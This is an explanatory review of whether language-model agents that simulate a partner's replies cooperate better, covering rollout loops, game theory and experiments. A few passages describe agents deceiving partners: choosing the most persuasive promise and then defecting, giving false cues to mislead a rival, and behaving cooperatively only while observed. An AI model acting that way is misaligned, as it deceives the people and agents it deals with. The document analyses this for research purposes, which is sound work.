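# Theory of mind in language-model agents: does simulating a partner's replies before acting improve cooperation?

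## What does it mean for an agent to simulate a reply before it acts?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use them to predict behaviour. Psychologists often test for it with a story about a false belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a boy called Maxi knows that there is chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to the green one. Psychologists then ask children where Maxi will look when he comes home. In the original 1983 experiment, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9. To answer correctly, a child has to set aside where the chocolate really is and predict what Maxi will do from his outdated belief.

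Adults use the same ability to plan what to say. Someone about to ask for a raise may imagine the manager's answer to two or three openings and choose the one that went best. Researchers now build programs that do something similar with a language model, a neural network that learns from a large body of text to produce likely continuations. The method is easy to build because the model that drafts one party's message can also draft the other party's answer when given a different prompt.

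A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads a situation and chooses the next message or action. Van Duijn and colleagues divide it into the model and a "harness", which is ordinary code that writes the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of what has happened. Here, "partner" means the other agent or person in the interaction, whether friendly or hostile. Much of the literature uses the word "opponent", even for games in which both sides can gain.

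### The loop

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, give a full version of the procedure, which they built for repeated bargaining between language models. The steps carry over to almost any exchange of messages:

1. The agent drafts N candidate messages. N is usually small (five, in this case). Repeated sampling from one prompt tends to give near-copies, so Liu and colleagues first ask the model for several different strategies and then for a message to fit each.
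2. For each candidate, a partner model generates the partner's reply. The partner model is whatever the agent uses to predict the partner, usually a language model with a prompt to play the partner's part. Here the prompt also contains the record of earlier episodes and an instruction to sum up the partner's habits before replying in its place.
3. The simulated exchange continues, with the agent's ordinary behaviour on one side and the partner model on the other. A simulated continuation of this kind, over one or more turns, is a rollout. Liu and colleagues run theirs to the end of the episode, because a bargaining game pays nothing until it is over.
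4. Each rollout gets a score. Where the game has a payoff rule, the rule supplies it. In open conversation there is no such rule, and a second language model usually has to estimate how well things went.
5. The agent sends the candidate with the highest score and throws the others away. When the real partner answers, the loop starts again.

Reply simulation is the core of this: generating the partner's likely response to a candidate before committing to it. As a formula, with $h$ for the conversation so far, the agent sends

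$$m^{*}=\arg\max_{m\in\{m_1,\dots,m_N\}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,q}\big[\,s(\tau)\mid h,m\,\big]$$

where $q$ is the partner model, $\pi$ is the agent's ordinary way of choosing its own later messages, $\tau$ is the finished rollout and $s$ is the score. In words: pick the candidate with the highest expected score under the partner model. In practice the agent estimates the expectation by running one or more rollouts per candidate and averaging.

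The maximum in the formula runs only over messages that the agent has drafted, so even a very good partner model is no use if all five drafts are bad. The agent's own later turns come from $\pi$, the plain policy without any simulation. The rollout therefore assumes that the agent simulates only at the current turn, which is false whenever the loop runs at every turn. Liu and colleagues point out that nesting the procedure, so that the simulated agent simulates too, could fix this, but the computation grows exponentially with each level and they mostly use one.

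### What the score decides

Suppose an agent has drafted two offers, a hard demand and an even split. If the partner refuses, both sides get nothing. The agent runs many rollouts for each offer and gets the following results.

| Draft | Partner accepts | Agent's payoff if accepted | Partner's payoff if accepted | Expected own payoff | Expected joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard demand | 60% | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
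| Even split | 90% | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.0 |

Own payoff is what the agent gains, and joint payoff is the sum of what all parties gain. An agent that maximises its own payoff sends the demand (0.6 × 10 = 6.0, versus 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for the split). An agent that maximises joint payoff sends the split (0.9 × 10 = 9.0, versus 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 for the demand). The two agents have the same partner model and rollouts, and differ only in $s$.

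So we can conclude very little about whether an agent will cooperate from the fact that it simulates its partner. If the 60% and 90% are exactly right, the selfish version predicts its partner perfectly and gains 1.5 points from doing so, while the partner's expected payoff drops from 4.5 to 1.2. The claims that an agent predicts well, that it acts better and that both parties get a better result are separate, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

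The example also gives a rough idea of how accurate the simulation has to be. Once the true acceptance rate falls below 45%, the demand no longer has the higher expected payoff for the agent, so a partner model that overstates this rate by more than 15 percentage points costs the agent money. With only five rollouts per draft, the split would also come out strictly ahead on the agent's own payoff about 22% of the time by chance alone.

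Liu and colleagues prove a general bound on the damage from a wrong partner model. The bound uses the total variation distance $\epsilon_h$ between the real partner and the model at each of the partner's turns, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any set of replies. If payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the simulated value of any strategy differs from its true value by at most the sum of the $\epsilon_h$ over the partner's remaining turns. The errors add up rather than multiply, but five remaining turns with an error of 0.05 each still give a bound of 0.25, which is more than the gap of 0.15 between the two drafts above on the same scale. For free text the bound may not help at all, because a partner can phrase the same refusal in countless ways. A model that gets every decision right and every wording wrong could have an $\epsilon_h$ close to 1. In practice,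 the model needs to correctly predict the features of the reply that change the score.

### Four designs that go by the same name

Papers on theory of mind in language-model agents describe at least four procedures that are easy to confuse, because in each one a model produces output about the partner.

The simplest method is to prompt the model, before each turn, to note what its partner probably believes, wants and feels, and then to write its message with that note in view. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a baseline in conversations between two agents with private goals, such as two campers with a single blanket. The model writes only one message and doesn't simulate a reply to it, so the procedure can't show whether a different message would have been received better.

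Predict-then-act goes one step further, in that the agent predicts the partner's next move once and then chooses a response. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a prompt of this type, Akata and colleagues' "Social Chain-of-Thought", for simple two-player games. Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, had earlier built a planner for a cooking game that follows a similar pattern without language. It infers from a teammate's steps which job the teammate is heading for, and gives up that job if the teammate is closer to it. Such an agent uses a single forecast, $P(b\mid h)$, the probability of the partner's move $b$ given the history $h$. Reply simulation requires $P(b\mid h,m)$, a separate forecast for every candidate message $m$. The two are the same in a one-off game where both players move at the same time, because the partner can't react to a move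 it hasn't seen. In a conversation, the purpose of the forecast is to predict how the partner will react to the message.

In the strict sense, "simulating hypothetical replies" refers only to the loop described above, in which the agent drafts several candidates, predicts a reply to each, and compares those replies to choose a candidate before it acts.

Finally, developers can run the simulations in advance and train the model on the messages that scored best. Hwang and colleagues' ToMAgent starts from an unfinished conversation. The model writes two hypotheses about the mental states involved and two messages for each, which makes four candidates. A second language model plays the partner for up to four further turns, and a third scores how far each party got towards its goal, from 0 to 10. Hwang and colleagues average the two parties' scores, keep every candidate with an average of at least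 9 (or the best one, if none reaches 9), and fine-tune the model on those candidates. Averaging the two scores ranks candidates the same way as adding them, so this is a joint-payoff design, whereas Liu and colleagues select on the agent's own reward. After training, ToMAgent writes one note and one message per turn and simulates nothing. It can't check a new message against a new partner, so any benefit from simulation has to come from what it learned in training.

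Some cases are borderline. The "refined" bargaining agent in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) generates several proposals and picks one with a second model call. This resembles the loop, but the description mentions no simulated reply, and the second call selects among the proposals directly. Liu and colleagues also tried one long prompt that has a single model brainstorm, simulate the partner's answers and pick a winner within its own reasoning. That counts as reply simulation if the model follows the prompt, which is harder to verify than when separate calls produce separate transcripts. In *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (2023), by Liu, Yen and colleagues, simulated listeners compare candidate messages two at a time and state which they prefer, so the simulation produces a judgment of the message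 instead of the next turn that a rollout would produce.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than language-model agents. Its best-known formal version is the Rational Speech Act model, which Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, proposed to explain how people choose and interpret words. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out in layers. At the bottom is a literal listener, $L_0$, who hears an utterance $u$ and spreads belief over all the states of the world $s$ in which $u$ is true. Above that is a speaker, who chooses words by simulating their effect on this listener:

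$$P(u\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s\mid u)-C(u)]\big)$$

Here $C(u)$ is the cost of saying $u$, and $\alpha$ sets how strictly the speaker goes for the best option.

Their worked example has three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to point out the blue circle and may use one word. "Blue" fits two objects, so the literal listener would pick the blue circle half the time. "Circle" fits only the blue circle, so the listener would always pick it. If both words take equal effort and $\alpha = 1$, the speaker says "circle" two-thirds of the time. As $\alpha$ grows, the probability of saying "circle" approaches 1, which matches the arg max of the loop. The words are the candidates, the literal listener is the partner model, and the score is the chance that the listener understands, minus the effort.

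The model adds another layer, a listener who reasons about that speaker. On hearing "blue", this listener gives the blue square a 60% probability, because a speaker who meant the circle would more likely have said "circle". The number of such layers is called the order of theory of mind. The literal listener, who ignores the speaker's reasoning, is at order 0, the speaker who predicts that listener is at order 1, and the listener who reasons about the speaker is at order 2. Most language-model agents with a partner model aim for order 1.

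Frank and Goodman meant their scheme to predict human judgments in small games with a handful of words. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, turned it into a working system for free text. Their program had to describe one of two pictures so that a person could tell which one it meant. A neural speaker sampled descriptions, a neural listener estimated how likely each was to lead to the right picture, and the program used the best. People chose correctly 81% of the time, against 69% with an earlier method. Accuracy rose with the number of samples, from 66% with one, which left no choice of description, to 75% with 10, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000.

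Andreas and Klein also saw that a program searching for whatever gets the right response from an imperfect listener model may find strings that work on the model but mean nothing to a person. To counter this, they combined the listener model's score with a second score for how likely a speaker would be to produce the sentence. The same danger applies to every later system of this kind.

One fixed listener model can't suit every listener. *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Neubig and Bisk, 2021) addresses this with a speaker that adjusts its model of each listener from a few observed actions. The speaker then sends the instruction most likely to produce the right next step, with a penalty for length. In the paper's kitchen example, the speaker tells the listener to cool a wine bottle, and the listener walks to the microwave. The speaker now lowers its estimate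 of the chance that this listener will find the fridge unaided, and tells it to walk to the fridge.

In all of these games speaker and listener win or lose together, so whatever is best for one is also best for the pair. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced "dialogue rollouts" in a negotiation where the best outcome for one party could differ from the best outcome for the pair. Two parties had to divide books, hats and balls that each valued differently, and neither could see the other's values. The agent drafted 10 candidate turns, simulated 5 complete continuations of each, and sent the turn with the highest average reward for itself.

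Against a program that only imitated human negotiators, rollouts raised the agent's average score from 5.4 to 7.3 out of 10 and lowered the other side's from 5.5 to 5.1. The combined score rose from 10.9 to 12.4, with all of the gain going to the agent. The effect was much smaller against people. The agent's score rose from 4.7 to 5.2, the human's fell from 5.8 to 5.4, and the combined score barely changed (10.5 to 10.6). The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 72.1%. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that the agent simulated its partner with a network trained to imitate people, which was close to a copy of the program but a less exact match for a real person.

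## When should foreseeing a reply help cooperation in principle?

Depending on the payoffs, foresight can benefit both parties, as in the picture-description games, or only the agent that has it, as in Lewis and colleagues' negotiations. A few games small enough to work out by hand show when a good forecast should lead to cooperation, when it should change nothing and when it can do harm.

### The stag hunt

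In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare without seeing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives typical payoffs: 4 each if both hunt stag, 0 for a hunter who goes after the stag alone, and 3 for anyone who hunts hare. If an agent in this game believes its partner will hunt stag with probability $p$, its expected payoff is $4p$ from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is the better choice only if $p > 0.75$.

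The table shows what each choice is worth with two partners, one who actually hunts stag 90% of the time and one who does so 60%.

| Partner's true rate of hunting stag | Agent hunts | Agent's expected payoff | Partner's expected payoff | Expected joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Stag | 3.6 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| 90% | Hare | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 60% | Stag | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 60% | Hare | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

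Suppose the partner hunts stag 90% of the time but the partner model predicts 70%. The agent then hunts hare, which lowers its own expected payoff by 0.6 points and the partner's by 3.6, so correcting the forecast helps both. With the 60% partner, a correct forecast leads a self-interested agent to hunt hare, and the expected joint payoff is 4.2 instead of the 6.0 it would be if a naively optimistic agent hunted stag. For every $p$ between 0.375 and 0.75, hunting hare is better for the agent but lowers the joint payoff. Better prediction can therefore reduce the joint payoff even in a game where neither player gains by exploiting the other.

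An accurate forecast can also fail to help cooperation. If each hunter expects the other to hunt hare, both hunt hare and both forecasts are correct. For both to hunt stag instead, one has to influence the other's choice. If one hunter moves first, in full view, the partner's best reply to stag is stag (a payoff of 4 instead of 3). An agent will discover this if it simulates the partner's reply to each of its own moves, but not if it has only a single forecast of what the partner usually does.

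Players in Lim and colleagues' cooking game share one score, so a better forecast can't help one player at the other's expense. Their planner raised the score with every kind of teammate, by about 27 points alongside a program that didn't model other players and by about 122 alongside a person. The relative gain was largest on maps with long walks between jobs, probably because two cooks heading for the same job waste more steps there.

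### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, although all would be better off if all cooperated. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-player case. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. They move at the same time and never meet again.

If the partner cooperates with probability $p$, the agent's expected payoff is $3p$ from cooperating and $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$ from defecting. Defecting is better by $1 + p$, which is positive for any $p$, so even a perfect partner model gives a self-interested agent no reason to cooperate. A perfect model also does not change the choice of an agent that maximises joint payoff, because the expected joint payoff is $5 + p$ from cooperating and $2 + 3p$ from defecting, and cooperating is better for any $p$.

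Many real people evidently care about more than their own money. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as the payoff for mutual cooperation increased, and participants' expectations of each other closely tracked the real rates. *Theory-of-mind Ability and Cooperation* (Ridinger and McBride, 2017) models this with a penalty of $k\beta$ for breaking a norm of cooperation, where $k$ measures how much a person cares about the norm and $\beta$ is the share of others she expects to follow it. In the paper's game, mutual cooperation pays 6 dollars each, mutual defection 3, lone defection 8 and lone cooperation 1. A person then cooperates when $k\beta \ge 2$. Someone with $k = 4$ cooperates if she expects at least half of the others to do so, so her forecast again affects her choice.

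Foreseeing the reply also matters to a selfish player if the partner sees the first move before replying. If a share $q$ of partners return cooperation and everyone answers defection with defection, then under the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating first earns an average of $3q$ and defecting first earns 1. A selfish first mover should therefore cooperate whenever $q$ exceeds one third.

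Accurate forecasts may still undermine cooperation over time. Wu (2025), in *Minds and cooperation*, models a population of conditional cooperators and defectors who play this sequential game. Cooperation can survive if first movers assume that others would act as they would, but it breaks down if they use theory of mind to anticipate that different partners may act differently. A likely reason is that people who project themselves onto others cooperate first only if they would also reciprocate, so only conditional cooperators achieve mutual cooperation. With accurate forecasts, selfish players also cooperate first whenever it benefits them, and they earn more than conditional cooperators when they move second.

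### Repeated play

Now let the same two players meet again after each round with probability $\delta$, the discount factor. The partner cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects for ever. Game theorists call this strategy "grim". Permanent cooperation is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. Defection brings 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation therefore pays when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 3\ \ge\ 5-4\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta\ \ge\ 0.5$$

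An agent can know exactly how this partner behaves and still fail to foresee the result if its rollouts are too short. The totals below use $\delta = 0.9$.

| Rounds in the rollout | Keep cooperating | Defect from now on | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.00 | Defect |
| 2 | 5.70 | 5.90 | Defect |
| 3 | 8.13 | 6.71 | Cooperate |
| No limit | 30.00 | 14.00 | Cooperate |

With one-step lookahead, the agent correctly predicts that its partner will cooperate this round, and it defects because the punishment falls outside the rollout. A three-round rollout includes enough of the punishment to deter defection. As $\delta$ falls towards 0.5, the rollout must be longer to do this, and at exactly 0.5 no finite rollout is long enough.

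The result also depends on what the agent assumes about its own later moves. If the two-round rollout lets the agent cooperate this round and defect in the next, that plan is worth 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5, more than the 5.9 from defecting now. The agent therefore cooperates, planning to defect in the next round, but when that round comes, the same calculation leads it to postpone the defection again.

All this assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If two self-interested players know, they both defect in that round because they have no future cooperation to protect. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

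Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because constant defection is also a best reply to itself. Suppose each player chooses either the grim strategy or constant defection, with $\delta = 0.9$. Two grim players get 30 each, and two defectors get 10 each. If one plays grim and the other defects, the defector gets 14 and the grim player gets 9. This is a stag hunt, and an agent does better by playing grim if the probability that its partner will too is more than 1 in 17. At $\delta = 0.6$, that threshold rises to 1 in 2. A forecast of the partner's strategy is therefore useful again, most of all when the future is just long enough for cooperation to be possible.

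*Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts* adds that the players may rank the good outcomes differently. In its example, Alice and Bob want to spend the evening together, but each prefers a different pub. Alice gets 20 and Bob gets 10 if they meet at her favourite, the payoffs are reversed at his, and each gets 2 or less if they end up apart. If Alice goes to Bob's favourite because she predicts he will be there, and Bob goes to hers for the same reason, they miss each other.

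### What messages add

Messages let an agent change what its partner knows or expects before either of them acts. Suppose the stag is in one of two valleys and only the agent has seen the tracks. A partner who has to guess picks the right valley half the time, so a stag hunt is worth 2 on average and both hunters do better with hare. A message that tells the partner which valley to go to raises the value to 4 if the partner understands it. If the partner understands it with probability $r$, the hunt is worth $4r$, which beats hare only when $r > 3/4$. An agent that simulates the partner's reaction to "meet me by the old oak" may discover that the partner knows two old oaks, and can reword the message to prevent a misunderstanding.

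Whether a promise is believable depends more on the game. In the stag hunt above, "I will hunt stag" is believable because a hunter who intends to catch a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and so gains nothing by lying. A hunter whose partner believes the promise also wants to keep it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" is less believable because a speaker who intends to defect gets 5 instead of 1 if the promise persuades the partner to cooperate. A self-interested agent that compares simulated replies in this game will pick the most persuasive promise and then defect.

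*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a task in which vision-language models, which process images as well as text, can use a partner model to compete or to cooperate. In the competitive version, an agent that doesn't model the other party approaches the box with the reward, while an agent that represents the other's beliefs gives false cues to lead its rival away from the box. In the cooperative version, an agent that represents its partner's beliefs makes its cues as clear as it can. An agent without a partner model might mislead someone by accident, but it can't choose a signal in order to create a false belief.

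### Is theory of mind a neutral capacity?

These games, like the earlier choice between a hard demand and an even split, support the general argument that the same partner model can serve any goal, so improving the model has no fixed effect on cooperation. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) accepts that theory of mind can enable both beneficial and harmful capabilities. It recommends working on mechanisms that specifically favour honest communication, such as trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations.

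The main reply is that agents rarely act in a vacuum, and that repeated interaction and reputation reward those who can recognise cooperators. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, simulate this with an agent they call the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility is

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j\ne i} R_j\,B_{ij}$$

where $R_i$ is its own payoff, $R_j$ is another player's payoff and $B_{ij}$ is its belief that player $j$ has the same utility function. It values others only as far as it thinks they are reciprocators too. To judge this, it has to consider what the others believe. If Alice refuses to help Bob straight away, she is probably selfish. If she refuses after Bob has refused her, she may be a reciprocator who took Bob for a selfish player.

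Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put these reciprocating agents in a population with selfish and unconditionally altruistic players, and let the higher-earning types spread. The selfish players won when each pair met fewer than three times. When pairs met at least three times, the reciprocators became the most common type and average payoffs rose. Reciprocators also did well when pairs met only once, if enough others could watch. But the selfish players won when observers misperceived 7.5% or more of what they saw.

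This is good evidence that theory of mind helps cooperators to survive, but it doesn't refute the neutral-capacity argument. The reciprocator's utility includes a conditional concern for others. Its selfish rival maximises only its payoff in the current game, much like a player who always defects. The simulation has no far-sighted selfish agent that models its partners, cooperates while they are watching and defects when they aren't.

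People appear to use theory of mind to manage how others see them. *Recursive Mind Reading Is Adapted to Reputation Management* (2025) found that the 87 participants in an economic game changed their strategy depending on whether observers could tell that they were acting for the sake of their reputation. People can gain a good reputation by only looking cooperative, so concern for reputation encourages real cooperation only to the extent that observers are hard to fool.

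### Do people with better theory of mind cooperate more?

Ridinger and McBride tested this with students who played the dilemma once for money. They measured theory-of-mind ability with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose which of four words best describes what the person in each is thinking or feeling.

Among 112 students who moved simultaneously, test scores did not predict cooperation, and high scorers were no better at guessing what the others had done. A second group of 104 played the version in which one player moves first. Each extra correct answer was associated with a chance of cooperating about 3 percentage points higher, both for first movers and for second movers whose partner had cooperated. High scorers expected more reciprocation, and their estimates were more accurate. With these payoffs, a selfish first mover should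 cooperate if at least 40% of partners reciprocate. Earlier experiments had typically found that 30% to 50% did, so a more accurate estimate could change whether a selfish first mover cooperates.

Ridinger and McBride conclude that theory-of-mind ability works through beliefs rather than kinder preferences, because the link between test scores and cooperation disappears once they control for expectations. It does disappear for first movers, although the original link was significant only at the 10% level. For second movers, the coefficient loses significance but only drops from 0.03 to 0.02. The students also reported their expectations after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit the choice.

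In a third experiment, 68 students each saw photographs of eyes and moved first against "someone with those eyes". A separate group judged how each such person would act, and the majority view set the reply. Students who scored higher on the ability test cooperated more with the eyes this group trusted and less with those it distrusted, so their overall rate of cooperation was no higher. For eyes that looked likely to defect, students who scored one standard deviation higher earned about 7 cents more, on an average of $3.20. The game used the same photographs as the ability test, which probably explains part of the link between test scores and performance in the game.

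DeAngelo and McCannon (2017), in *Theory of Mind predicts cooperative behavior*, found the opposite in a prisoner's dilemma, where people with higher theory-of-mind ability cooperated less and earned more. Ridinger and McBride's model can explain both results. If people with higher ability simply have less scattered beliefs about others, they will cooperate more than average in a group that cares a lot about the norm and less than average in a group that cares little.

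The answer is clearer when partners share a goal. Carrier Management (2023) describes an experiment with over 400 people in which each member of a pair saw clues the other couldn't, and the two had to combine them to solve a puzzle. *It is not all about you* (2023) reports that pairs of two high scorers made fewer errors than pairs of two low scorers, and speculates that they recovered better from misunderstandings.

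### What experiments should find

If this analysis is right, tests of language-model agents should show the following.

- In a stag hunt with the payoffs above, an agent with a working partner model should switch from hare to stag as the partner's actual rate passes 75%. An agent that hunts stag more often with every partner, reliable or not, has only become more optimistic.
- In a one-shot dilemma with simultaneous moves, simulation should leave a self-interested agent's cooperation rate unchanged. If the rate rises, the extra prompt has probably changed the agent's goal, for instance by drawing attention to the partner's feelings.
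- When partners can react, cooperation should rise with reciprocators and fall with defectors. An average over a mixed group of partners could hide both effects.
- In a repeated dilemma against a retaliating partner, longer rollouts should produce more cooperation, and a known last round should reduce it.
- Where interests conflict, better foresight should make messages more persuasive whether or not they are true, so experimenters need to record truthfulness and the partner's payoff.
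- In a one-shot dilemma, switching the score from own payoff to joint payoff should change behaviour much more than improving the partner model.

Experimenters also have to measure cooperation separately from prediction. In *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) score a manager agent's cooperation by the share of its engineers whose actions it predicted correctly. A manager would therefore get a perfect score for correctly predicting that every engineer would refuse to help.

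## Does predicting the partner's next move help agents coordinate?

The simplest test of whether prediction helps is to have an agent that coordinates badly predict its partner's next move before choosing its own, and see whether the two do better. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports this test with GPT-4.

### GPT-4 and the partner who takes turns

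Their game was the Battle of the Sexes, which has the same structure as Alice and Bob's choice between two pubs, but with football and ballet as the options. If both players choose the same activity, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise, neither gets any points. Both players know from the start that they will play ten rounds.

People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns, so Akata and colleagues wrote a simple program that alternates between the two options. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round. It matched the program in half the rounds and earned 50 points, while the program earned 35. If GPT-4 had also taken turns, each would have earned 85, so always choosing its favourite was a mistake even for a purely selfish player. GPT-4 did the same when the researchers renamed the options, paid in dollars or coins, or presented the game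 as a cooking competition.

GPT-4 could predict the pattern, though. When the researchers asked it, as a player, what the program would do next, it answered correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it read the same game as an onlooker. The forecast didn't affect its choice, probably because the ordinary prompt asked only for a choice, in a single token (a word or part of a word), which left no room to write down a forecast and work out what followed from it.

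Social chain-of-thought, the researchers' method, has the model predict its partner's move before choosing its own. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes the prompt that follows the prediction, which typically asks the model what is best for it to do given that forecast. With this method, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5, when its predictions had become reliable. It matched the program in 8 of 10 rounds, which works out to 71 points for GPT-4 and 65 for the program, both higher than before.

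That rise was with GPT-4 as player 1. With GPT-4 as player 2, the rate of matching the same program fell from 50% to 30%. The models always gave their most likely answer, and all the rates are multiples of 10%, so each probably comes from a single ten-round game. Neither the rise nor the fall is strong evidence on its own.

Prediction also helped when the partner was stubborn. Two ordinary copies of GPT-4 matched in only 6 of 10 rounds, so neither can have earned more than 60 points. When player 2 predicted player 1's move before choosing its own, it gave in every time, and player 1 earned 100 points while player 2 earned 70. Both gained, but most of the gain went to player 1, which made no predictions and never compromised.

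The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction. The ordinary agent answers at once, while the predicting agent writes more text and also gets a reminder to look for its own best move. A prompt that asked for the same amount of reasoning about something other than the partner might have helped too. The best evidence that the forecasts mattered is that GPT-4 started to alternate just when they became correct.

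Akata and colleagues also had GPT-4 play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again. They then told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and it defected in all ten rounds. This fits the earlier argument that a known last round leaves a self-interested player no reason to cooperate, however well it predicts its partner's moves. But GPT-4 started cooperating again when the researchers pointed out that its partner could make mistakes.

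### The experiment with people

Akata and colleagues then recruited 195 people online to play ten rounds of each game. The participants knew that the other player might be a person or an artificial agent, but they all played GPT-4. One group faced the ordinary version, and the other faced the version that predicted its partner's move before choosing its own.

In the Battle of the Sexes, people who played with the version of the agent that predicted their moves matched its choices more often (regression coefficient 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.51). They also scored more points (0.74, interval 0.32 to 1.15), which matters because many studies of language-model agents report only the agent's own score. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly (0.24, interval 0.05 to 0.42), but people's scores did not detectably change (0.10, interval −0.31 to 0.51).

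After each game, participants guessed whether they had played a person. They were more likely to think the predicting version was human, with a coefficient of 0.54. The article shows the shares only as bars in a chart, and the confidence interval printed for this result (0.05 to 0.42) doesn't contain the estimate. The same interval appears beside the result for joint cooperation, so it is probably a copying error. Seeming human also doesn't mean that an agent coordinates well, since one that sometimes gives way may just look less mechanical than one that makes the same choice ten times.

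The models in this study, which also included Claude 2 and Llama 2, are now several generations old. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a one-token reply is no longer a realistic baseline. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports that the same kind of prompt raised payoffs across the language models it tested, and that the size of the increase depended on how well each model did without the prompt. But the paper used the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to work or shirk and the other decides whether to check on them. Each player gains by outguessing the other, so a higher payoff is no evidence of better coordination.

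### Keeping score of guesses about the partner

An agent can only work out some partners' strategies over several encounters. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces an agent that writes down its guesses about a partner's strategy and checks them. The agent runs on GPT-4 and moves around small grid worlds from Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer test games.

As it plays, the language model writes hypotheses in plain words, such as "this player always picks rock". It then predicts the partner's next choice separately under the newest hypothesis and under each of up to five earlier ones. A correct prediction earns the hypothesis a reward $r$ of 1, and a wrong one earns −1. The hypothesis's value $V$ then moves part of the way towards the reward:

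$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

Once a hypothesis's value $V$ reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis and stops writing new ones. Until then, it uses its most recent guess. If $V$ starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row are enough (0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76). A single wrong prediction lowers even a value of 1 to 0.4, so the agent quickly abandons a hypothesis when the partner changes its behaviour. The agent still predicts before it acts, but it predicts the partner's whole strategy.

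Cross and colleagues tested the agent against pre-programmed players in 30 scenarios, with five episodes of each. The closest comparison is with PlanReAct, an agent that uses the same prompts and also makes a high-level plan, but doesn't form hypotheses about the other player.

In the competitive game, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players collect their weapons from a map, the agent had the highest average score in all nine two-player scenarios. Against a player that always chose rock, it earned 50.5, compared with 15.6 for PlanReAct. Their scores were much closer (23.2 and 21.1) against an opponent that always countered the agent's previous move. In the eight-player version, the agent came first in six of eight scenarios.

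In the collaborative game, two cooks on either side of a divided kitchen make soup together. With a skilled partner, the agent scored 628 and PlanReAct scored 403. With a semi-skilled partner, they scored 499 and 456, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score. With a partner that did nothing useful, they scored 427 and 293, but another baseline, which reviews its own past play, scored 398. The evidence for better coordination therefore comes mostly from the games with the skilled partner.

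The mixed-motive game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and here the results depended on the partner in much the way that the theory predicts.

| Partner's strategy | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 78.7 | 78.8 |
| Always defects | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| Cooperates, then defects | 20.9 | 24.9 |
| Tit-for-tat (copies the agent's last move) | 52.5 | 42.2 |
| Defects, then switches to tit-for-tat | 42.1 | 36.8 |

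The agent gained only when its own behaviour could bring about cooperation, not when the partner would do the same thing regardless. Cross and colleagues describe how, when partners began by defecting, the agent defected too, which pushed them into conditional cooperation, and then cooperated itself. Over all ten scenarios it averaged about 41 points, compared with about 38 for PlanReAct and about 49 for OPRE, a reinforcement-learning agent trained on the game. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE scored higher simply because it is better at moving around and collecting things.

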